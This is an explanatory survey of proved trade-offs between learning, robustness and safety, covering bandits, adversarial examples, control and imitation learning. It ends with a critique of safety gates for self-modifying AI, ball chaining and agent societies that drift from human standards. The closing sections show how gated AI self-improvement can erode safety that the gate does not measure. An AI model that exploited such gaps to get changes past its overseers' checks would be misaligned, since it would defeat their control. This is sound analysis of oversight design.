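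These are worst-case results. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples is at most exponential in κ if no link in the chain is too weak. Learning is therefore manageable when κ is small, as it is when inputs act on most variables directly. Their hard example relies on noise that disturbs only one variable, and they left open whether noise disturbing every variable would remove the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that the difficulty can remain. Some plants are easy to identify because noise excites all of their behaviour, yet the number of samples needed to stabilise them still grows exponentially with dimension.

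### Exploring on a budget

None of these bounds includes an explicit safety requirement. The simplest problem that does is a version of the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a company that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any time.

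Suppose the current design earns an average reward of 0.5 per round, so total reward must stay above 0.45 per round. Each round with the current design adds 0.05 to the margin above that minimum. An untried design may earn nothing, which would reduce the margin by 0.45. The company therefore needs nine rounds with the current design to offset each experiment, so at most one round in ten can be exploratory.

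The limit loosens as the company learns. If the new design turns out to earn 0.4, each trial uses only 0.05 and half of all rounds can be trials. If it earns 0.6, each trial adds 0.15 to the bank and there is no limit. Conservative UCB, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, follows this logic. It picks the option that could plausibly be best, pessimistically estimates the bank balance after trying it, and uses the default instead if that estimate is negative.

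With K alternatives, n rounds, a default payoff m and an allowed shortfall α, this algorithm's regret is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αm),

where L is a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The first term is what an unconstrained learner would pay, and the second is the price of safety. It is added to the regret once and hardly grows with time. A cruder method, which plays the default until it has banked enough to cover all future experiments, multiplies the whole regret by about 1/(αm), which is 20 in the example.

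Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches, apart from logarithmic and constant factors. If n is large enough, any algorithm that meets the revenue constraint has, in some environment, a regret of at least

max{ K/(51.5 αm), √(Kn)/7.2 }.

The first term grows as the allowance shrinks, so this is a true trade-off bound between safety and the speed of learning, though a mild one. With an allowance of 10% and m = 0.5, the safety term never exceeds the ordinary exploration term in the range the theorem covers. With an allowance of 1%, it is larger only until about 780 rounds per alternative. In simulations where the default had a reward of 0.5 and the best option had a reward of 0.6, Conservative UCB eventually performed nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

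The problem may be harder when an adversary chooses the payoffs. The best guarantee Wu and colleagues found for that case has a safety penalty proportional to 1/(αm)², or 400 instead of 20, and they did not know whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

### Constraints with no allowance

As α goes to zero, the budget for experiments disappears. A company that may never fall below its current revenue can't try anything that might pay less. It could keep its old design and meet the constraint forever, so when α is zero, a fixed rule does have a guarantee that no exploring learner can match. For any α above zero, a learner can explore and still guarantee that it meets the constraint.

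A revenue constraint also lets later gains offset earlier losses. Many safety constraints don't allow this, so a learner needs extra data to be sure of meeting them. Suppose a machine has a fast setting whose average wear is exactly at a legal limit and a slow setting whose average wear is below the limit by a margin ζ. The learner has measured the fast setting's wear to within an error e. If small violations are acceptable, it can use the fast setting all the time. If they are not, it must use the slow setting for a fraction of about e/ζ of the time, in case it has underestimated the wear.

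To lose no more than a fraction ε of its output, the learner needs the error e to be about εζ instead of ε. Error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so meeting the constraint strictly takes about 1/ζ² times as many samples, or 100 times as many when the margin ζ is 0.1. Because the measurements are noisy, the constraint still holds only with high probability.

### When safety costs little

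Constraints can also help a learner. The two plants from earlier, with (a, b) equal to (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.2), behave identically under u = −0.5x. Suppose the state has reached 2, close to a safety limit, and the controller brakes harder than usual with u = −1.5. The first plant moves to 0.5 and the second to 0.4, apart from noise, so the safety correction distinguishes the plants without an added probe.

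Schiffer and Janson analysed this effect for linear plants with a single state variable that must stay within a safe range. They showed that the exploration caused by the constraint can offset the performance lost to caution, so regret still grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. This exploration comes from corrections near the limit, so a plant that seldom gets there benefits less.

Safety requires even less sacrifice when the learner can see how an option would have done without trying it, as an investor can see the returns of shares they didn't buy. For this setting, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge, which mixes a trusted baseline with an ordinary learning rule and shifts weight away from the baseline only as evidence accumulates against it.

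The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only like log² T. Regret against the best option grows like √T if an adversary chooses the losses, and roughly like log T if the losses are random and one option is clearly best, with extra logarithmic factors in both cases. Each rate is close to the best achievable for that goal alone, so adding the baseline guarantee barely worsens the learner's regret. The guarantee holds only on average, and single runs can do worse. If the adversary reacts to the learner, the proof also requires a limit on how strongly it can react.

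Like the problem above, conservative bandits require a learner to stay close to a trusted default while it looks for something better. This requirement reduces performance in the bandit because the learner can get information about an alternative only by taking the risk of trying it. A simulator, a set of historical records or a trial on a small copy of the plant would reduce this loss by providing information without that risk, to the extent that it predicts how the real plant behaves.

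### Predictability

Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, proved a bound in which fixed rules have a lasting advantage. They simulated Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, on two options that each gave a reward half the time. Over 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds each, the number of times it chose the first option varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. The variation didn't affect the expected reward, but it would matter to two video creators whose traffic depended on the algorithm.

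Chen and Lu measure this instability by S, the largest standard deviation of the number of times the algorithm picks an option. If R is the worst-case regret after T rounds and S the worst-case instability, then every algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero satisfies

R × S ≥ C T^(3/2)

for some positive constant C once T is large. An algorithm with the lowest possible regret, of order √T, must therefore have an instability proportional to T, which is as large as it can be.

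This happens because, after 10,000 rounds, a learner can't reliably distinguish two equal options from two whose payoffs differ by 0.01. To keep regret low, it has to shift quickly towards the better option when the payoffs do differ by about that much. When the options are equal, it will therefore sometimes mistake chance variation for a real difference and shift just as quickly towards one of them at random.

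A rule that takes the options in strict rotation has zero instability. Any algorithm that learns, meaning its average regret goes to zero, must have instability that grows faster than √T. This is a proved tradeoff between adaptivity and predictability. The difficulty of the environment can't explain the instability, because the rotation rule has none in the same environment.

This is still a trade-off bound, not a conservation law. Chen and Lu designed algorithms that come close to the limit at every point along it, but others, such as exploring for a while and then committing to one option, fall well short and could improve on both measures. Instability in this sense also doesn't mean danger, because the bound covers how often the learner picks each option, and the spread of its total regret need not rise as its average regret falls. The bound would matter for safety where someone has to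 predict or certify what a system will do, and not only how well it will perform.

### How fast the costs fade

The bounds differ in how the average cost per round changes as a run gets longer. The table below compares a run of 10,000 rounds with one of a million.

| Cost | Growth with time T | Factor by which the average per round falls |
|---|---|---|
| Probing an unknown linear plant (Simchowitz and Foster) | √T | 10 |
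| Start-up without a stabilising controller (Chen and Hazan) | Paid once | 100 |
| Keeping within a 10% revenue allowance (Wu and colleagues) | Paid once, apart from logarithms | Nearly 100 |
| Loss relative to a baseline with full information (Hu and colleagues) | At most log² T | About 44 |
| Instability of a learner with the lowest possible regret (Chen and Lu) | T | 1 (no change) |

Among the rows, only revenue and instability come from proved limits on two properties that a designer might want together. The product of samples and probing energy in the work of Tsiamis and colleagues also comes from such a limit. The first two rows are lower bounds on regret alone, and the fourth is a guarantee that one algorithm achieves. Among the proved trade-offs, the loss due to safety in the bandit problem shrinks towards zero per round, while instability does not shrink unless the designer accepts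 higher regret.

A small average loss offers little reassurance if the loss comes all at once. The start-up loss in the table averages out fastest, but it occurs in the first moments, when the plant's state is growing and the controller has not yet learned which way to push. A backup controller known to stabilise the plant removes most of this loss, which is a reason to give an adaptive system one before it starts to learn.

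The averages also shrink toward zero only if the plant stays the same. If it changes completely every 10,000 steps, the learner has to start again each time, and in the rough calculation above the average stays at about 0.02 per step.

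## Accuracy against robustness in learned predictors and controllers

Many learned systems stop learning before they are used, so they have no adaptivity to trade for safety. But they may face a different trade-off, where tuning for the best average performance makes them fragile to small worst-case changes. An early example in control was Doyle's result that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins. In machine learning, the claim comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, usually too slightly for a person to notice.

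Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly whatever an attacker does within a set limit, which in the most common benchmark is about 3% of the brightness range for each pixel value. Nobody can check every possible alteration, so published figures count the images still labelled correctly after a standard set of attacks, and the true robust accuracy may be lower. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by attacks made as it learns.

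### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus noise of variance 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as y only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time.

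An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can't flip the reliable feature, but can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can do much better on both measures. Suppose one is 99% accurate without an attack. Even if all its errors fall among the 5% of examples where the reliable feature is wrong, it must still go against that feature in 80% of them. The attacker can make each of the other 95% of examples look like one of these exceptions, and the classifier will then wrongly go against the reliable feature at least 80% of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p, a clean accuracy of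 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p). At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

This is a trade-off bound that more data can't loosen, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the probabilities exactly. It holds only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the attacker is strong enough to reverse the weak features.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for in-context learning, in which a model with frozen weights learns a new task from examples in its input. This form of adaptation doesn't remove the trade-off, even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples of each. Like the problem above, the theorem concerns overlapping classes.

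### The reply from real images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked whether real image classes overlap. For each test image in four datasets, it found the nearest training image of a different class. The distances below are the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual limit on the attacker | Smallest distance to another class |
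|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for attacks smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. An altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. Every distance in the table is more than twice the attacker's limit, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict for these images. This argument doesn't apply to the problem of Tsipras and colleagues because its noise is unbounded, so any combination of features can occur with either label.

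The argument has a gap, because the perfect classifier depends on every image that could belong to each class, while the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues also excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. Their theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to train one.

Their experiments suggest that the problem in training is poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network reached 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on new ones. The network was therefore flexible enough to achieve both goals. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, often helped. On the house numbers, it raised one defence's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

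### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In practice, the gap is still large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary network had 99.5% clean accuracy. Where Bunzel found results for an ordinary network of identical design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

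However, clean and robust accuracy have improved together. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% and 71.1% for the previous leader. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from a larger network and longer training. Both models also relied on synthetic training images. In a shorter test against a somewhat weaker attack, a network reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only on the original images, and 94.4% and 73.8% when 90% of the training mix was synthetic.

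Their training method also has a setting that gives more weight to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points. Raising it to 6 lowered both accuracies. An engineer who adjusted only this setting would see a trade-off over part of its range, even though more data improves both measures.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how the benchmark defines a correct answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier would keep the original label on those images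 and so disagree with people.

This evidence suggests that most of the gap between 75% and 90% comes from data and methods, though closing it may not be practical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match people, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why progress on robustness is slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while by the same measure real photographs of one class vary in about 10. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones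 had regions with fewer directions, but even the best had far more than 10. This is a correlation, supported by a calculation in a toy model, and it doesn't show that a network has to lose accuracy to shrink these regions.

### Controllers that rely on perception

A misclassified image does more harm when a controller acts on it. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. A learned program turns each image into a measurement with some error, and a linear filter combines the measurements into an estimate. Engineers choose the filter based on the errors they saw in training, perhaps in clear weather, but rain can make the errors much larger.

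A simpler case shows the conflict. Suppose a quantity varies randomly from step to step with variance 1, and a sensor adds noise of variance R. The filter multiplies each reading by a factor K, which gives an average squared error of

(1 − K)² + K²R.

If R is 1, the best K is 0.5. A smaller K relies less on the sensor, which reduces accuracy in normal conditions but limits the error when the sensor gets worse.

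| Filter | Error when R = 1 | Error when R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| K fixed at 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| K fixed at 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| K re-tuned to the current noise | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that this trade-off is strict for linear filters with a fixed gain. Among filters with the lowest error possible for their sensitivity to the noise level, the most accurate, the Kalman filter, is also the most sensitive, and every reduction in sensitivity increases the error in normal conditions. In their simulation, a vehicle followed its planned path more closely with the Kalman filter under the expected noise, but a less sensitive filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times as large.

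The theorem doesn't cover the last row of the table. A filter that monitors the spread of its readings can detect the change in noise and adjust K, after which it does better than both fixed filters. It performs poorly until it detects the change, and an attacker might mislead it, but in this problem adaptivity reduces the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

### The price of preparing for the worst

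Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, analysed a controller that knows the plant and measures its state exactly. Ordinary random noise disturbs the plant, and so does an adversary with a limited energy budget. The simplest such plant is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + disturbance,

with a cost of x² + u² per step and the feedback rule u = −kx. For k between 0 and 1, the average cost under noise of variance 1 is (1 + k²)/(1 − (1 − k)²). The most cost an adversary can cause per unit of disturbance energy is 1 + 1/k².

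| Feedback gain k | Average cost under random noise | Worst-case cost per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.7 | 1.64 | 3.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first row has the lowest possible average cost and the last row the lowest possible worst-case cost, and the problem does not allow both at once. Reducing the worst case adds much more to the average cost toward the last row. Moving from 0.618 to 0.8 adds under 6% to the average cost and removes almost two thirds of the avoidable worst-case cost. Moving from 0.8 to 1 adds another 17% and removes the rest.

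Lee and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on this extra average cost for plants with any number of variables. The upper bound grows as the plant becomes less controllable, meaning that the inputs have less effect on some of its variables. To test this, they simulated a plant in which the controller changes a velocity, and a position changes by ρ times that velocity at each step. The smaller ρ was, the more performance the robust controller lost in ordinary conditions. Tsiamis and colleagues found that weak links of this kind between variables also made plants slow to learn.

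In a simulated Boeing 747, the robust controller did almost as well under random noise as the controller designed for that noise, and better when the average disturbance drifted slowly. Lee and colleagues also show that a fixed linear rule is optimal for each of the control objectives they study. Since the plant and the adversary's budget are already known, changing the rule during operation would not improve performance.

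### Small errors in a feedback loop

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions of an expert, which may be a person or another policy. The training score measures how closely the actions match at each step. In use, each action affects what the policy observes next, so small errors can build up. Suppose an expert holds the plant's state steady, while one copy makes it grow by 1% per step and another, with an equal error in the opposite direction, makes it shrink by 1%. Both copies get the same training score, but after 1,000 steps the first has made the state about 21,000 times as large and the second has shrunk it to almost nothing.

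*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that as a network learned to control simulated walking robots, its one-step error fell smoothly, but its total reward, which reflects how far and how stably the robot walks, fluctuated widely, even between one weight update and the next. Each update uses a small random batch of data, which shifts the weights slightly at random, and the feedback loop between network and robot amplified the effects of those shifts.

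The swings persisted when Block and colleagues supplied new demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger networks and standard methods against overfitting didn't stop them either. Smaller updates and larger batches did help, but slowed training or required more computation. The best remedy was to run the policy with a moving average of its recent weights,

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × current weights,

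where γ is a small number. This reduced the swings in every setup they tried and never hurt performance. The instability therefore came from the training method.

In a smaller experiment, Block and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, which also take their own output as input. They trained a model with 270 million parameters on simple children's stories and had it continue one story after successive updates. After one update, a boy and his dog fought over a ball, and after the next, they shared it. Averaging the weights made training steadier here too. The experiment measured how far the texts diverged, which doesn't show that the stories got worse.

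Better training can't remove all of the problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The errors of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially even when the plant and the expert are both stable. For policies that choose from a discrete set of tokens, as language models do, the growth is at most polynomial.

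*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from this result for changing more than the learning procedure. With action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at a time, so errors feed back into the loop less often. This suits plants that are stable by themselves, since an unstable plant needs correction between those actions. Exploratory data collection pushes the expert off its usual path so that the recordings show how to recover. The learner fails because ordinary recordings contain too few mistakes and corrections to learn from. The plants alone don't force this failure, since the expert already controls them well.

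## Theorems about systems that modify themselves

A policy with frozen weights needs only one safety proof, but a system that keeps rewriting its own weights or code needs either a proof that covers every later version or a gate that approves only changes that keep the system safe. Several 2026 papers claim to prove that such systems face unavoidable limits. One does prove a bound on how quickly a gate can approve improvements while keeping its total risk low. Two others, one about isolated groups of AI agents and one about programs that can rewrite all of their own code, draw conclusions that go well beyond their proofs.

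### How a gate's errors limit its approvals

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens considers a system that proposes a change to its own parameters at each step. A gate measures some features of the change and then accepts or rejects it. The gate's false acceptance rate δ is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change, and its true acceptance rate a is the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the values of δ over an endless run to have a finite sum, which leaves a positive chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. The values of a should have an infinite sum, so that the gate never effectively stops approving safe changes.

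The two rates are linked because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Let R be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often safe changes produce a given set of features than unsafe changes do. Let g be 1 when the gate accepts and 0 when it rejects. Averaging over the unsafe changes gives

δ = average of g, a = average of R × g.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then gives

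a ≤ √(average of R²) × √δ.

The first factor depends only on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap, so the gate can't alter it. Making δ a hundred times smaller therefore lowers the upper limit on a by a factor of ten. Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality, which is more general and gives a ≤ Cδ^β for exponents β between 0 and 1. An exponent closer to 1 gives a stricter limit at small δ, but it requires very large values of R to be rarer.

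Suppose δ is 1/n² at step n and the features follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. With β = 2/3, the constant C is about 2.72, so a is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These limits add up to about 9.8 over infinitely many steps, so a gate this strict would approve fewer than ten changes on average, even if every proposal were safe.

The bound also covers a gate that learns from its earlier decisions, because the bound applies at each step to whatever rule the gate is using. Learning can help only by finding features that better separate safe changes from unsafe ones.

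### A million proposals

Scrivens also calculates the best possible result for a run of fixed length. Suppose the gate gives each change a single score, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, the best gate accepts every change that scores above some threshold.

With a million proposals and a total risk budget of 1, the best plan is to set δ to one in a million at every step. This requires a threshold of 4.75. About 87 in a million safe changes score above that threshold and are approved by the gate.

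The gate approves 87 changes if all the proposals are safe, and one on average if all of them are unsafe. If half are safe, it approves about 44 safe changes and has a 39% chance of approving at least one unsafe change.

A longer run helps little. Increasing the number of proposals a hundredfold, to 10,000, raises the ceiling to 33, which is less than three times its previous value. The same formula, applied to other separations, shows that better features help far more.

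| Separation between safe and unsafe changes | Most approvals from a million safe proposals, risk budget 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | About 2,900 |
| 3 | About 40,000 |
| 5 | About 600,000 |

The first row is realistic for a gate that uses only the weights. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens made random changes to the controllers of three simulated robots and measured separations of 0.06 to 0.09. A designer who runs each changed controller in simulation gets much more informative features, but each proposal then takes much more computation.

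The ceiling also limits only the number of approved changes, not their size. Eighty-seven large improvements could add more capability than half a million tiny ones, so the ceiling doesn't limit how capable the system becomes.

### What the bound leaves open

The total risk can be finite while the total of approvals is infinite. If δ falls like 1/(n ln² n), for example, its sum is finite. For the bell curves above, the best gate's true acceptance rate is then roughly e^√(2 ln n) times δ. This factor eventually outgrows ln² n, so the total of approvals is infinite and the gate meets both of Scrivens's goals.

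Scrivens concedes that the impossibility theorem doesn't cover such schedules, because it requires δ to fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Slower schedules are still subject to the ceiling for runs of fixed length, which limits the speed of improvement. An appendix contradicts the concession in the main text by claiming the impossibility for every schedule with a finite total risk B. The claim doesn't follow from the appendix's argument, because the last step bounds the number of approvals after N proposals by a multiple of N^(1−β)B^β, which grows without limit as N increases.

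The ceiling's slow growth depends on the bell curves. If a gate that accepts a fraction δ of unsafe changes could accept a fraction √δ of safe ones, the same budget would allow 1,000 approvals from a million proposals instead of 87. Letting δ fall like 1/n² would then meet both goals. Scrivens's theorem excludes this case by assuming that large values of R are rare enough. An engineer would find that assumption hard to check, because it concerns changes that look safer than almost all unsafe changes.

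The companion paper's experiments add little support for the theorem. Scrivens tried 18 gates on a controller with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and none met both goals. One neural network accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. But any gate with a constant error rate has an infinite total risk by definition. The experiments show that these gates were poor, but only a gate that tightens its threshold over time could test the theorem.

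### A ball of safe changes

Scrivens's way around the theorem is to prove that a whole region of changes is safe. Take a controller that has passed its safety test, and let m be its margin, the closest that the robot comes to any obstacle in the test. Let L be the sensitivity, meaning the furthest that the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. If the new weights lie within a distance

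r = m/L

of the old ones, the path shifts by less than m and the robot still misses every obstacle. The gate only has to measure the distance between two lists of numbers, which takes 0.01 milliseconds compared with 410 for the full test. The guarantee covers the start and target positions in the test and no others.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification. But the distance check accepts or rejects changes just as a classifier does, so its success can't come from being a different kind of rule. The theorem assumes that unsafe changes can occur wherever safe ones do, which is false inside the ball because every change there is safe. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a classifier that learned to accept only changes inside the ball.

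This escape limits how far the system can move. For the robot with 240 weights, the margin was 0.326 and the estimated sensitivity was 44.6, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The random changes Scrivens used to test the classifiers were typically about 0.155 long, or 21 times the radius, and in a comparison at that size none of them fell inside the safe ball, so all were rejected. When Scrivens made the changes about 30 times smaller, all 500 proposals fell inside the ball and were accepted, so a gate that accepted everything would have made no mistakes either.

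The paper's headline figures of 87 approvals for a classifier and 500,000 for a verifier aren't directly comparable. The classifier's figure assumes a mixture of safe and unsafe changes that are hard to tell apart, while the verifier's assumes changes small enough that half of them fall inside a region with no unsafe ones.

The equation m = L × r gives only a sufficient condition for safety, because many changes outside the ball are safe too. It therefore does not establish a fixed exchange between safety margin and freedom to change, although it resembles the limits that projection places on an adaptive controller's gains. The proved radius also depends on how tight the sensitivity bound is. In Scrivens's tests with provable bounds, the radius fell from 0.0090 for a network with 84 weights to 0.00003 for one with 17,408.

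### Moving the ball

A system that reaches the edge of its ball can take the full safety test again and start a new ball from there. Scrivens calls this ball chaining and describes it as unbounded safe improvement. The table shows one run of ten balls for each of three tasks. Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm.

| Task | Margin, first and last ball | Radius, first and last ball | Performance, first and last ball |
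|---|---|---|---|
| Robot among obstacles | 0.357 → 0.050 | 0.050 → 0.007 | 0.197 → 0.213 |
| Reacher, no obstacles | 2.9 → 5.6 | 0.07 → 0.78 | −11.9 → −8.7 |
| Reacher with obstacles | 0.046 → 0.001 | 0.084 → 0.005 | −11.8 → −9.8 |

The margin grew in the second task because Scrivens defined safety there as a reward above −20, so any improvement in performance also improved safety. In the other two tasks, better performance took the system closer to the obstacles. The margin shrank and the radius shrank with it, and in the last task performance stopped improving halfway through. These runs don't support the word "unbounded", but they suggest that whether safety and improvement conflict depends on how close the best-performing behaviour is to the edge of what is safe.

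In one of five repetitions of the last task, the gate also accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. Scrivens had estimated the sensitivity in these runs from samples instead of proving a bound on it, so the guarantee depended on the estimate being accurate.

The same weakness matters more for language models. Scrivens tested the ball on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. The test counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. This measures whether the model still works, but a model that predicts text well can still give dangerous advice.

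All 50 changes that Scrivens sampled inside the ball passed, as did 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The margin of 16.31 and the estimated sensitivity of 0.168 would give a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, so the cap set the boundary in this test. If any of the eight failures lay within the uncapped radius, the sensitivity estimate was too low and the formula would have classified an unsafe change as safe.

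A larger experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and tested its safety with adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, the model passed every check during 200 steps of fine-tuning. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks and finished with a score of 0.98, which counted as unsafe. Scrivens had calculated the radius in the first run from a margin of 1.0, the score for passing on every prompt. But a margin should measure the distance to the nearest failure, and a single failed prompt was enough for the model to count as unsafe.

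### What proof-based gates miss

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Scrivens, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove two results that bear on the proposed escape. The first concerns gates that accept only changes proved to be improvements. The best-known such design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected score.

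Such a gate never approves a bad change if its proof system is sound. But when the changes can be arbitrary programs, it must miss infinitely many good ones. A computer could list every change the gate would accept by working through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the true improvements, because confirming one may require knowing that the old program would have run forever. The gate may still accept infinitely many improvements, so the theorem doesn't show that progress must stop.

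The second result concerns a gate that approves many changes in a row. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the test's time limit on each, so it scores zero. An update speeds up one task and breaks another. The score rises to one, but the program now solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores five and solves only five tasks in total.

Every approval in this example is correct by the gate's measure, and no program is trying to trick the gate. Ball chaining could lose unmeasured kinds of safety in the same way, because each new ball starts with the same limited test. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in their example. They also show that a gate with random decisions or hidden code still fails on some program. Their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

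### Isolated societies of agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a broader claim about groups of language-model agents that learn from each other. They argue that such a group cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people and stay as safe as it was at the start. They call this the self-evolution trilemma.

In their model, the agents produce N texts in each round, may filter them by some internal rule, and then retrain on what is left. Let π* be the distribution of outputs that human safety standards would call for, and let Θₜ be the weights of all the agents after t rounds. Isolation means that the next weights depend on the present weights and on chance, but not on any fresh information about π*. The history then forms a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before:

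π* → Θ₀ → Θ₁ → Θ₂ → …

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, applies to every such chain:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that isolated agents can't gain information about the human standard. The sign is ≤, so this information can stay constant forever, although Wang and colleagues write that it "inevitably decays". It stays constant if the society keeps a copy of its original weights and adds new skills alongside them.

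A model can also contain information about a standard without obeying it. A model trained to do the exact opposite of what people want would contain just as much information about their wishes as an obedient one. Moreover, if π* is one fixed distribution, as the definitions suggest, the mutual information is zero from the start because there is no uncertainty to reduce. The inequality is useful only if one treats π* as unknown and drawn from a range of possible standards.

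### Behaviours that no sample contains

The argument for actual decline is separate and starts from limited samples. If the agents produce some safe behaviour with probability P, the chance that it is missing from N texts is

(1 − P)^N ≤ e^(−NP).

For a behaviour with probability 1/N, this is about 37%. Wang and colleagues then assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything close to it appears in the sample, the behaviour's expected probability falls by at least a fraction η, apart from a leftover term r_N. The decay comes from this assumption, which they don't derive from how neural networks learn. They also put no limit on r_N, so it could cancel the decay.

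The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. The simplest learner copies the frequencies in its sample. Under this learner, a behaviour with probability 1/N disappears in 37% of rounds but becomes more common in others, and its average frequency doesn't change. Rare unsafe behaviours disappear as easily as rare safe ones. If the society starts mostly safe, most runs of this learner would end with only safe behaviours left.

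Real training may well be less neutral. Retraining agents on whatever wins an argument or finishes a task could favour unsafe behaviour and might undo their initial safety training. That would be a plausible reason for safety to decline, but it depends on what the training rewards, which isolation alone doesn't determine.

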